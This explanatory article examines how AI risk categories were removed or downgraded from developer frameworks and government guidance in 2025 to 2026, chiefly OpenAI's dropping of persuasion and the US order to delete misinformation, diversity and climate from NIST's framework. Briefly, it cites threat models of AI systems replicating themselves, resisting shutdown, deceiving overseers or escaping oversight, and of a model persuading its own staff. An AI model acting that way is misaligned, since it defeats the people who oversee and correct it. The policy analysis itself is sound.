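# Removal and downgrading of AI risk categories from official and developer risk lists

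## Risk lists and how a category loses its place on them

Governments, AI safety institutes and the companies that build the most capable AI models publish lists of the risks they test for, manage or study. Typical entries are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, biased decisions and the spread of false information. Most of the lists are only a few years old, and their publishers revise them often. Several entries have been removed or downgraded since February 2025. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, moved persuasion out of the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The US government ordered the removal of misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main guidance on AI risk, and the UK excluded bias from the focus of its AI institute. Observers disagree about whether politics, commerce or better evidence explains these changes, and about how much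 the changes matter.

A *risk list* is any document or mandate in which an organization names the AI risks it will test for, manage or study. It can be a long technical framework or a paragraph in a ministerial announcement.

### What a list does

A risk list matters most because it determines what people test. In its first Preparedness Framework, the "Beta" of 2023, OpenAI promised suites of evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do) for four "Tracked Risk Categories": cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Only risks in the Tracked Categories go through the process described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Staff measure a model's ability in each category and compare it with two capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger a duty. At "High", the model could amplify existing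 routes to severe harm, and the company must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. At "Critical", the model could open new routes, and the safeguards must also be in place during development. Staff write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, an internal advisory group reviews both, and the company's leadership decides.

Risk lists also influence how staff time and money are allocated. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a research consortium that began with more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST divided the consortium's work among six task groups, including a revived group on chemical and biological security. Members have no obvious obligation to work on a hazard that has no task group.

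Outsiders also use these lists. California fines large developers up to $1 million for violating their own published frameworks, though Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Since the fine is for breaking the developer's own promises, a developer that promises less leaves the state less to enforce under that provision.

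There is little sign that developers have another process for catching risks their lists leave out. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Nine of the twelve scored zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI conceded that its list was almost certainly incomplete and set up a dedicated workstream for adding new categories, but it did not carry that commitment into the 2025 version.

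A published list doesn't fully record what a company does, since a developer may keep testing for a risk it has removed or neglect one it still lists. The median framework scored 18% overall, so developers' commitments are fairly loose even for listed risks.

### Four kinds of list

*Developer frameworks*, or frontier safety frameworks, are published documents in which a company says which severe risks it tests its strongest models for and how it will respond to the results. Each company writes its own list of risks and can change it. Twelve companies published a framework after a summit in Seoul in 2024.

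*Government guidance* is not binding, but companies borrow from it. The leading example is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF, 2023), which covers harms to individuals, communities, society and the environment and lists fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy systems. OpenAI names it among the standards that informed its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), so removing a category from the AI RMF could eventually change a company's own procedures.

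*Institute mandates* define the work of government bodies that study and test AI models, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. Ministers and agency heads can change a mandate by announcement. Changes can also add work, as when the White House asked CAISI in 2025 to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

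*Binding law and codes* contain the risk lists that a developer cannot edit. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. In the EU, companies can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The code covers "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable of those models.

### Removal, downgrading and other changes

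*Removal* takes a category off a list entirely. In its *2025 AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration told NIST to eliminate references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" and climate change from the AI RMF. Such references stay in place until the order is carried out, and in August 2026, more than a year later, NIST described the revised version as in progress. This delay is not unusual for the plan. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), agencies had by then completed a public output for only seven of its 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54.

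*Downgrading* keeps the category but weakens the duties attached to it. OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological threats in 2023, but since April 2025 it has kept them as a Research Category, its term for a capability under study that does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Duties can also weaken across a whole framework while its categories stay the same. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to having outside teams attack its safeguards to find weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues found that by August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted documents.

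*Relocation* moves a risk to another document or team, which may or may not carry equal duties. OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the best-known case. The company said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. This looks like a removal to anyone who reads only the Preparedness Framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced commitments through successive versions of developer frameworks and collected companion documents to tell removals from relocations. Zhu counted a commitment as relocated if it survived only in one of those documents or in a non-binding section.

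*Renaming* changes the word but not the substance. Pure cases are rare. One is the order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions did not change. NIST's consortium is a mixed case. In May 2026 it lost the words "Safety Institute" from its name and gained a new emphasis on innovation and adoption. One of its six task groups will look for remedies for misinformation in language models that intelligence analysts use, although NIST is to delete the word "misinformation" from another document.

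*Narrowing of remit* leaves a risk for others to assess. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the first edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the narrower scope and want the report to complement other assessments of these broader concerns, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

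*Re-listing* means that a removed risk returns to a list, either because the same body restores it or because a law requires it. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework, a second document written to meet the Californian and European rules. It covers harmful manipulation, which means distorting people's beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause harm. Several recent lists use this name for the dangerous part of persuasion.

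Outright removal seems to be less common than weakening. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven developers. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% were downward, meaning the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. For eight of the revisions, the developer had published some account of what it changed. Those eight contain 148 weakenings, 31 removals and eight relocations, for a total of 187 downward changes. These proportions are a rough guide, because a single commitment is far smaller than a risk category and language models did most of the coding under one author's supervision. Developers also added 173 new commitments in the same twelve revisions, so the frameworks are not simply shrinking.

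A category can lose its place on a risk list even when nobody has judged the risk absent. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A risk can fail one of those criteria and still do a great deal of damage. For instance, the company says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which concerns testing rather than the size of the danger. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the concerns they leave out. The administration said its reason for changing the AI RMF was to protect free speech, which doesn't depend on how much misinformation there is.

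### Main events, February 2025 to September 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Governments hold the AI Action Summit in Paris, after earlier summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and Seoul (2024) |
| February 2025 | The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and places bias outside its focus |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI moves persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and creates Research Categories |
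| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice, with harmful manipulation among the systemic risks |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House tells NIST to delete misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF |
| August 2025 | xAI weakens its commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind issues version 3.0 of its framework, with less precise thresholds for several risks |
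| 1 January 2026 | California's frontier AI law takes effect |
| February 2026 | The second *International AI Safety Report* leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, drops its commitments to pause unilaterally |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework |
| 29 May 2026 | NIST renames the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium |
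| August 2026 | NIST still describes the AI RMF revision as in progress |
| 29 September 2026 | President Trump orders federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" |

### Three explanations

The political explanation is that a new government has a different view of which harms the state should address, and officials rewrite the lists to match. On this account, the size of the risk hardly matters. A government that regards work on misinformation as a threat to free speech will want misinformation removed from the list however widespread it is.

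The commercial explanation is that keeping a risk on the list is expensive. Someone has to build the tests, run them before each release and write safeguards if the results are bad, and bad results can delay a product that rivals are already selling. A clause in OpenAI's 2025 revision makes the link to competition explicit by saying that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, subject to conditions, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Governments can also have commercial motives when they want AI companies to invest in their country.

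List owners would presumably most like the evidential explanation to be true of them. Someone measures the risk and finds it smaller than people feared, or finds that tests before release reveal little about it and that monitoring afterwards works better. The list owner then spends its effort where it does more good. Some removals of this kind ought to happen, because a list that could never drop anything would be a poor guide to priorities.

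Each explanation leads one to expect something different.

| | Political | Commercial | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after a change of government or minister, often at several public bodies together | Close to a product launch, a rival's release or a new cost of compliance | After new studies or test results |
| Stated reasons | Values and national priorities | Focus, practicality, the conduct of competitors | Measurements, and criteria applied to them |
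| New evidence cited | Little or none | Some, chosen to suit | Yes, in enough detail for others to check |
| Return of the category | When power changes hands | When a law, customers or a scandal make its absence expensive, and then with light duties | When later measurements show a larger risk, whoever is in office |

Some of these predictions are more useful than others. Stated reasons are the easiest to find but probably the least reliable, because a body can always act for one reason and give another. They are also incomplete. Under a strict definition, Zhu counted a change as silent if the developer's own account failed to identify both the commitment and the direction of the change. By that measure, 70% of downward changes were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer intent from this gap, because the people who write these accounts may simply be fond of the new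 measures they helped design. Still, anyone who judges motives from announcements has a less complete record of downward changes than of strengthenings.

The timing of a revision is harder to fake, but it often fits two explanations. AI companies release models so often that almost any revision falls near a launch, and a company may revise its list in the months after an election for reasons unrelated to the election.

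A category's return is more informative than its removal, provided the reason for the return is known. When OpenAI re-listed manipulation, it presented the new framework as a way to meet legal requirements, and it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". Re-listing it after an alarming test result would have supported the evidential account. The episode shows that a legal duty can put a risk back on a list, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone had changed their mind about the danger.

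Comparing lists from different bodies is another way to check why categories were removed. Researchers in London, Brussels and San Francisco can read the same published studies, so if evidence drives removals, lists in different places should change in roughly the same way. Political removals should depend on which government is in charge, and commercial ones should cluster among competing firms.

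A single removal can have more than one explanation. A company may have sound evidence that a risk is small but act on it only when a launch makes the saving attractive. A minister may want a category gone for political reasons and find that the agency's scientists already had doubts about measuring it. To identify which factor the decision depended on, it helps to ask whether the category would have stayed if the election had gone the other way, the competitor had been slower, or the test results had been worse.

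## OpenAI's case for removing persuasion from its framework

OpenAI treated persuasion as one of its four Tracked Risk Categories from 18 December 2023 to 15 April 2025. It explained the removal in a few sentences and did not publish the analysis behind it, so anyone who wants to judge the decision has to look up the company's earlier commitments on persuasive models and apply its new criteria themselves.

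### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

OpenAI defined the category as the risk of a model convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through fixed text or in conversation. It measured models against human persuaders. The company reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one grassroots conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model that matched a given standard of human persuasion could produce similar material at almost no cost, and the four levels describe how persuasive that material would be.

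| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams, much like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
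| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: the model could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest" | A weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI did not define a country-wide change agent. Presumably it meant someone who can shift opinion across a whole nation.

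OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model that scored Low or Medium after safeguards. If a model scored High before safeguards, OpenAI had to strengthen its security against theft of the model and delay release until safeguards brought the score down to Medium. Restricting access to trusted users could count as such a safeguard. If a model reached Critical, the company promised to stop developing its capabilities unless safeguards brought the score down to High. It also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not begin Critical-level tasks without explicit instructions. The same rules applied to every category, so on paper OpenAI could have to hold back a model for being too persuasive, just as it could for helping people make bioweapons.

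Besides propaganda, the persuasion category covered OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering (attempts to trick people into giving away access or secrets). OpenAI described its full list of risk categories as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It called its risk levels speculative and expected to refine them. But any team proposing a change to the framework had to submit a written case summarizing the evidence for and against.

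Persuasion never held up a release under these rules, but OpenAI's recent models had risen to Medium in this category by the time of the revision, as Axios noted in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. Medium was one level below the point at which the company would have had to act.

### What changed in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said that it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it dealt with many lesser harms elsewhere. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, told Axios that the framework exists to focus on catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI."

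OpenAI then set out five criteria. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets all of them:

- *Plausible*: it is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: at least one plausible threat model in the area would lead to severe harm as defined.
- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using the tools of about 2021.
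- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or no feasible measure can remedy it.

Four of OpenAI's five criteria have counterparts in the framework that Meta (2025) had published in February, and OpenAI said in a footnote that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria. The wording is nearly the same except on severity, which OpenAI measures in deaths and dollars, while Meta asked for a "catastrophic" outcome with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. Meta had no separate criterion for measurement, though it asked for threat scenarios that its staff could simulate. It used the criteria to support a list of two domains, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and said it might remove outcomes that stopped meeting them. OpenAI therefore took criteria that a competitor had largely designed for a shorter list and applied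 them to its own longer one. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published that June by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives similar features as the reason some risks need special governance. This agreement is weak evidence that the criteria are right, because companies that consult one another tend to agree. It does suggest that OpenAI did not invent the criteria to get rid of persuasion, although the figures for deaths and dollars do not appear in Meta's version.

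OpenAI also abolished the Low and Medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. This is nearly true, since release decisions depended on the line between Medium and High, which survives in some form as the High threshold. But the lower levels had let outsiders see a model getting closer to that line. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the lower levels did little, since any decent model would by then score at least Medium, but he was sorry to lose a common scale for comparing models and a chart of the results. For persuasion, outsiders lost both the scale and the results, because OpenAI now promises to publish test results only for Tracked Categories.

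There is also disagreement about how much listing a risk achieves. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorts the framework's provisions by whether OpenAI allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. It finds that the company requests research and evaluation for a small minority of the risks in a catalogue kept at MIT and demands them for none. It also finds that the chief executive may override all safety recommendations.

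Events in 2026 suggest that tracking a risk category can affect how OpenAI handles a model. OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused work on the model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at that level and said the finding required stronger safeguards. Under the current framework, no persuasion test can lead to such a finding. That could change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework with help from outside organizations.

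### Persuasion against the five criteria

OpenAI explained the removal by writing that the framework covers risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The company comes closest to saying that persuasion fails on severity, because a footnote to the first phrase defines severe harms in terms of deaths and dollars. It did not say whether persuasion meets the other four criteria, so any conclusion about them is inference.

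The definition of "severe" counts deaths and dollars, so it almost automatically leaves out an election swung by AI propaganda, which kills nobody directly and has no obvious price, however bad one thinks it would be. Persuasion at the old High level therefore probably fails this criterion, as OpenAI implied. The old Critical level is harder to dismiss, because a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest could be used to manipulate a laboratory technician or the operator of a power grid. The criterion requires only one plausible threat model somewhere in the capability area, and in 2023 OpenAI had described a model that persuasive as a weapon for controlling nation-states. It did not explain why that scenario no longer counted. It may have decided that no model would ever become so persuasive, but if so, it did not publish its reasoning.

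Persuasion would probably count as *plausible* by the standard that OpenAI applied to AI self-improvement. The argument depends on the same scenario, and a skeptic could fairly object that OpenAI had described a frightening ability without tracing any path from it to mass death, and that nobody had shown such an ability to be possible. But OpenAI tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which isn't much of a causal pathway either.

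*Measurable.* Before the removal, in a February 2025 safety report on deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long answers, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. It wrote that the real risk depends not only on a model's ability to produce persuasive content but also on how the content is personalized, distributed at scale and presented to people over time. Many of the influence operations it had caught on its own platform involved repeated exposure or emotional reliance. The company's three tests captured little of this. One compared a model's rebuttals of a stated opinion with rebuttals by humans. In the other two, the model tried to get GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to donate money in a simulated game or to say a particular word.

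Tests like these hardly "closely track" a severe harm, so persuasion may well have failed this criterion as it stood. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn (2025) for *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, also thought persuasion was difficult to evaluate before release. Better tests would probably have to follow real people for weeks, which would have been awkward for OpenAI because it was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up with the releases.

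*Net new.* Persuasion seems to meet this criterion. People ran scams and propaganda campaigns long before 2021, but an outcome also counts as new if the scale, the actor or the cost is new, and the 2023 category was based entirely on persuasion being cheap. A small group that could afford the equivalent of a national campaign staff would be doing something it could not do in 2021.

*Instantaneous or irremediable.* Opinions usually change slowly, and opponents have time to answer. Mowshowitz thought this criterion was the only technical explanation for the exclusion, and saw some sense in it, since testing before release matters less for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. The objection was that persuasion can disable the remedy, because people whom a model has persuaded may no longer want to stop it and may believe that nothing is wrong. Mowshowitz expected this problem to begin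 well below the old Critical level.

The strength of the objection depends on how many people a model can persuade at once. Anyone it fails to persuade can still raise the alarm, so the harm can be remedied, but there may be no remedy if it can persuade nearly everyone who talks to it, including the staff responsible for it. Persuasion therefore probably fails this criterion at the strength OpenAI had measured by early 2025, but would meet it at the strength the company had described as Critical. The framework is supposed to prepare for models that do not exist yet, so the Critical level ought to count.

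### Remedies outside the framework

OpenAI also argued that many of the challenges around AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". As its own contribution, it cited its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for recording where media came from, and its support for bills in Florida and California on the provenance of AI content.

The argument is strongest for material that circulates in public. If a faked video reaches millions of people through social networks, the company whose model made it can repair only part of the damage, and labels that show the video's origin may help. Such labels help much less when someone talks to a chatbot every evening and already knows that it is an AI. Outsiders do not normally see that conversation. The framework provides for outside testing of models, but only in the Tracked Categories and only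 when OpenAI decides that a release warrants it.

OpenAI still tracks other risks that call for public action, and it could have handled persuasion the same way. For biological weapons at the Critical level, it promises both to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness and to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, it plans to support better defensive policies and tools alongside its own controls.

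OpenAI said it would also keep applying its Model Spec, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning, and investigating misuse. The Model Spec, its set of rules for its models, bars the use of its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

These measures have some value, and some may do more good than a test in which one chatbot asks another for money. But the main ones were in place before the April revision, so they did not replace the Tracked Category. In its February 2025 report on deep research, OpenAI had described training its models to refuse political persuasion tasks and had promised additional monitoring and investigation of influence operations. The April revision removed the scored test before release and the threshold attached to it. Goldman and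 Kahn summarized the result as a shift from assessing models before release to watching how people use them afterwards.

### Why persuasion did not become a Research Category

OpenAI demoted several other capabilities in the same revision. It split the old model autonomy category into parts and separated nuclear and radiological weapons from chemical and biological ones.

| Capability | Before April 2025 | After April 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
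|---|---|---|---|
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked Category | A distinct risk that is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
| Long-range autonomy (carrying out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction) | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research Category | Threat models not yet mature enough |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation (surviving, copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown) | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research Category | Threat models not yet mature enough |
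| Nuclear and radiological | Tracked, with chemical and biological | Research Category | Secrecy prevents full study, and the physical barriers are high |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Neither | Does not fit the criteria, and many of the challenges need society-wide solutions |

A Research Category carries lighter duties. OpenAI commits to developing its threat models, improving the science of measuring the capability, and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. Its internal Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies a change in practice. The company does not have to measure the capability before each release. If findings on autonomous replication are worrying, OpenAI plans to start tracking it.

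The entry requirement is also lower. A capability belongs here if it does not meet the five criteria but has "the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm". Nuclear weapons clearly qualify because of their severity, but OpenAI cannot properly test whether a model could help someone build one. In the deep research report, OpenAI had concluded from unclassified information that the model could not meaningfully help anyone do so, and added that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy.

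If persuasion failed only because OpenAI could not measure it, it should have become a Research Category, since the company created these partly for capabilities that need more study before it can measure them rigorously. The same is true if it failed because persuasion works slowly or because people can partly undo it. Of the five criteria, only severity can explain why OpenAI left persuasion off both lists, and then only if persuasion has no potential even to contribute to severe harm. The criteria therefore explain why persuasion fared worse than nuclear weapons only with that premise, which is much stronger than anything OpenAI argued for.

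The rest of the document fits poorly with that premise. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy to include "successful social engineering attacks when needed", and it lists deception among the ways a model might undermine its safeguards. OpenAI had tested both abilities under persuasion in 2023. It evidently still believes that fooling people can contribute to severe harm when it is a step in a cyberattack or in an escape from oversight. OpenAI removed the separate persuasion category, which centered on mass influence on opinion, but kept social engineering and deception under other headings.

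Perhaps OpenAI thought a Research Category would duplicate work that other teams were already doing on influence operations and emotional reliance. That would be a sensible administrative reason, but it would also apply to nuclear weapons. OpenAI already trained its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons and tested those refusals outside the Tracked Categories, yet it still made nuclear capability a Research Category.

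### The immediate reception

Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed criticism. Mowshowitz accepted the nuclear demotion, regarding biology as by far the biggest threat in that group, but objected to the autonomy demotions because autonomy was advancing quickly and a new benchmark, RepliBench, had just suggested that models were close to being able to replicate themselves. The removal of persuasion, however, was the change Mowshowitz was "definitely not okay with", having counted its inclusion among the best features of the first framework because comparable frameworks at other companies lacked it.

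This criticism rests on the old Critical threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that society and other teams at OpenAI should handle much of the work on Medium-level persuasion. But no public response could cope with a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests, and Mowshowitz did not think OpenAI should hand off even the High level. Mowshowitz was also unconvinced by the measurement objection, because a company that cannot yet quantify a risk can still write down what High and Critical would look like and make a cautious qualitative judgement. This answers the objection fairly well, but a qualitative judgement is less objective and easier to bend when a launch is near.

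Goldman and Kahn collected other reactions the day after the announcement, including one from Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe. Krishna read the revision as a change of approach, in which OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing rules on model development and use, instead of treating it as a core risk category. This reading is close to OpenAI's own account. Krishna added that it remained to be seen how the approach would work in politics.

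Others were harsher. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. The definition of severe harm doesn't account for such differences, since it counts deaths and financial losses regardless of who suffers them. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered, without offering evidence, whether the company was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it. Persuasion fits that description, because OpenAI's models had reached Medium. However, deep research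 had also reached Medium in each of the other three categories, and OpenAI continued to track cybersecurity and biology.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but his complaint was about fine-tuned models (existing models given further training for a particular purpose), not the removal of persuasion. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question. Under the new text, a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. Adler was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

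The anonymous researcher supported the removal, finding it reasonable to handle disinformation through the terms of service and considering persuasion more amorphous and ambivalent than weapons or hacking. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the removal "seems right to me", despite calling OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety and saying that it abandoned its promises whenever convenient. Stein-Perlman was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception but much less worried about models changing people's views, the risk OpenAI had concentrated on.

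Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Both expect OpenAI's leadership to do what it wants whatever the framework contains, and both worry about models that deceive the people dealing with them. They differ over whether the old category was a useful way to watch for that deception. Stein-Perlman seems to have the stronger case on the tests OpenAI ran, which showed little about dangerous manipulation. But the Critical threshold described exactly that danger, and OpenAI removed it along with the tests, so Mowshowitz has the stronger case on that point.

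OpenAI could have split persuasion and kept only part of it in the framework. It had just split model autonomy into three capabilities and sorted each separately. Similarly, it could have left mass political influence to the usage policies and put manipulation of individuals among the Research Categories. If it was unsure how to measure manipulation, it could then have worked on the problem in public. In May 2026 OpenAI did list harmful manipulation by name, but in a separate document written around legal requirements.

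## The US government's case for deleting misinformation, diversity and climate

The Trump administration explained its changes to the AI RMF even more briefly than OpenAI explained the removal of persuasion. The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tells NIST in one sentence to delete misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (DEI) and climate change, and gives the reasons in a single paragraph. Three officials wrote the plan: Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Their reasons apply fairly well to misinformation, partly to DEI, and hardly at all to climate change.

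### The stated reasons

In the plan, the US federal government argues that because AI will influence how people educate their children, do their jobs and consume media, developers must build it with free expression in mind and government policy must not interfere. It adds that the AI it buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". It uses the same argument to recommend that CAISI test Chinese models and that agencies buy language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias".

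Free speech is a reason for the government not to intervene, but its wish for truthful AI is a reason to do so, at least as a customer. The government did not explain which reason applies to which deleted subject.

### The free-speech argument

Trump had made most of the argument on 20 January 2025, in an order against what it called federal censorship. The order accused the previous administration of using the fight against misinformation as a pretext for pressing online platforms to suppress lawful speech. The accusation had some support, since Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had written to Congress in August 2024 that senior officials repeatedly pressured the company over posts about COVID-19. People in power will be tempted to define misinformation in their own favor, and even people without that motive make mistakes. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the virus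 was man-made, but it stopped that May, after the question of its origin had reopened.

NIST's framework is voluntary, but legislators can give its advice legal force. For example, a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defense to companies that substantially comply with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework. Even without an order, a cautious company then has a reason to train its model to avoid claims that an official might later call misinformation, including disputed claims that turn out to be true. Users will seldom notice because they see only the answers the model gives, whereas people can complain when a platform deletes their posts.

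The case against naming DEI is similar. In February 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google paused the feature and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Trying to make a model more representative can therefore make it less accurate, and a government document that endorses diversity presumably adds to the pressure on developers to make their models representative.

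On this view, deleting the words restrains the government but still lets officials deal with narrower problems. Georgetown University's CSET, a research center on technology and security, notes that the plan has a section on fabricated media in the courts. A defender could argue that forged recordings belong on a government list because a court can establish whether a recording is genuine, while "misinformation" is not limited to things a court can establish.

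None of this applies to climate change, because recording how much electricity a training run uses does not police anyone's opinion. The plan's introduction suggests a likelier motive when it rejects "radical climate dogma" as an obstacle to building data centers and power plants. CSET also points out that the plan's proposals for new energy include geothermal, fission and fusion but leave out solar and wind. The climate deletion seems to be part of the administration's energy policy, which also suits companies building data centers.

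### What the AI RMF contains

The free-speech argument is a good reason to draft carefully. Whether it also justifies deletion depends on what NIST wrote. CSET found that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so NIST has nothing to delete under that heading.

The other two subjects do appear. NIST asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. It also wants decisions informed by teams that are diverse in discipline and professional experience as well as demographics. Deleting these passages would take little editing.

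Bias is harder to remove because it appears throughout the document. "Fair, with harmful bias managed" is one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST distinguishes systemic bias (from institutions and society), computational and statistical bias (from things like unrepresentative data), and human-cognitive bias (from how people think). It says all three can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. In the summary, NIST warns that AI systems without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" for individuals and communities, but says proper controls can help manage them.

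Federal law also limits what NIST can delete. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with Kratsios that January, traces the framework to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required NIST to create it. The act lists fairness and bias among the aspects of trustworthiness that the framework must define. NIST could therefore remove the phrase "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", but it could hardly drop bias as a subject.

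NIST asks organizations to assess and document the environmental impact of training and running their models. The summary also names sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI. These passages are about the resources AI uses and contain no position on climate policy.

### The Generative AI Profile

Much more of the targeted content is in the Generative AI Profile (*NIST AI 600-1*), which NIST published in July 2024 to apply the framework to systems that produce text, images and other media. Three of the twelve risks in the profile closely match the subjects in the instruction.

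| Subject to delete | AI RMF (2023) | Generative AI Profile (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No specific mention | "Information Integrity", including large-scale disinformation campaigns |
| Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion | Workforce diversity and diverse teams; fairness and harmful bias as a related theme | "Harmful Bias and Homogenization" |
| Climate change | Harm to the environment and planet; the impact of training models | "Environmental Impacts", including carbon emissions |

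The profile is also more concrete. NIST illustrates the risk to information integrity with a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which went viral and briefly pushed down the stock market. It illustrates bias with image generators that underrepresent women and racial minorities when a user asks for pictures of chief executives or judges. It also cites an estimate that training a single large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York.

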